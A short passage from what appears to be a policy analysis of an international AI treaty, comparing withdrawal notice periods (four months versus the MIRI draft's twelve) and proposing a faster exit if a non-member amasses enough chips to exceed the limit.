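A short notice period also helps a party that wants to leave for its own advantage. If China or the United States announced its withdrawal, the others would have four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare, after which it could immediately start training with its installed chips. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and requires the departing country to remove or disable its large chip clusters, though a government that leaves in order to use them would probably refuse.

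Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the treaty might be able to build frontier AI, and would leave it out if none could. A treaty could therefore have two notice periods. Parties could leave quickly if inspectors confirmed that a non-member had assembled enough chips to exceed the limit, and would otherwise have to wait a year.
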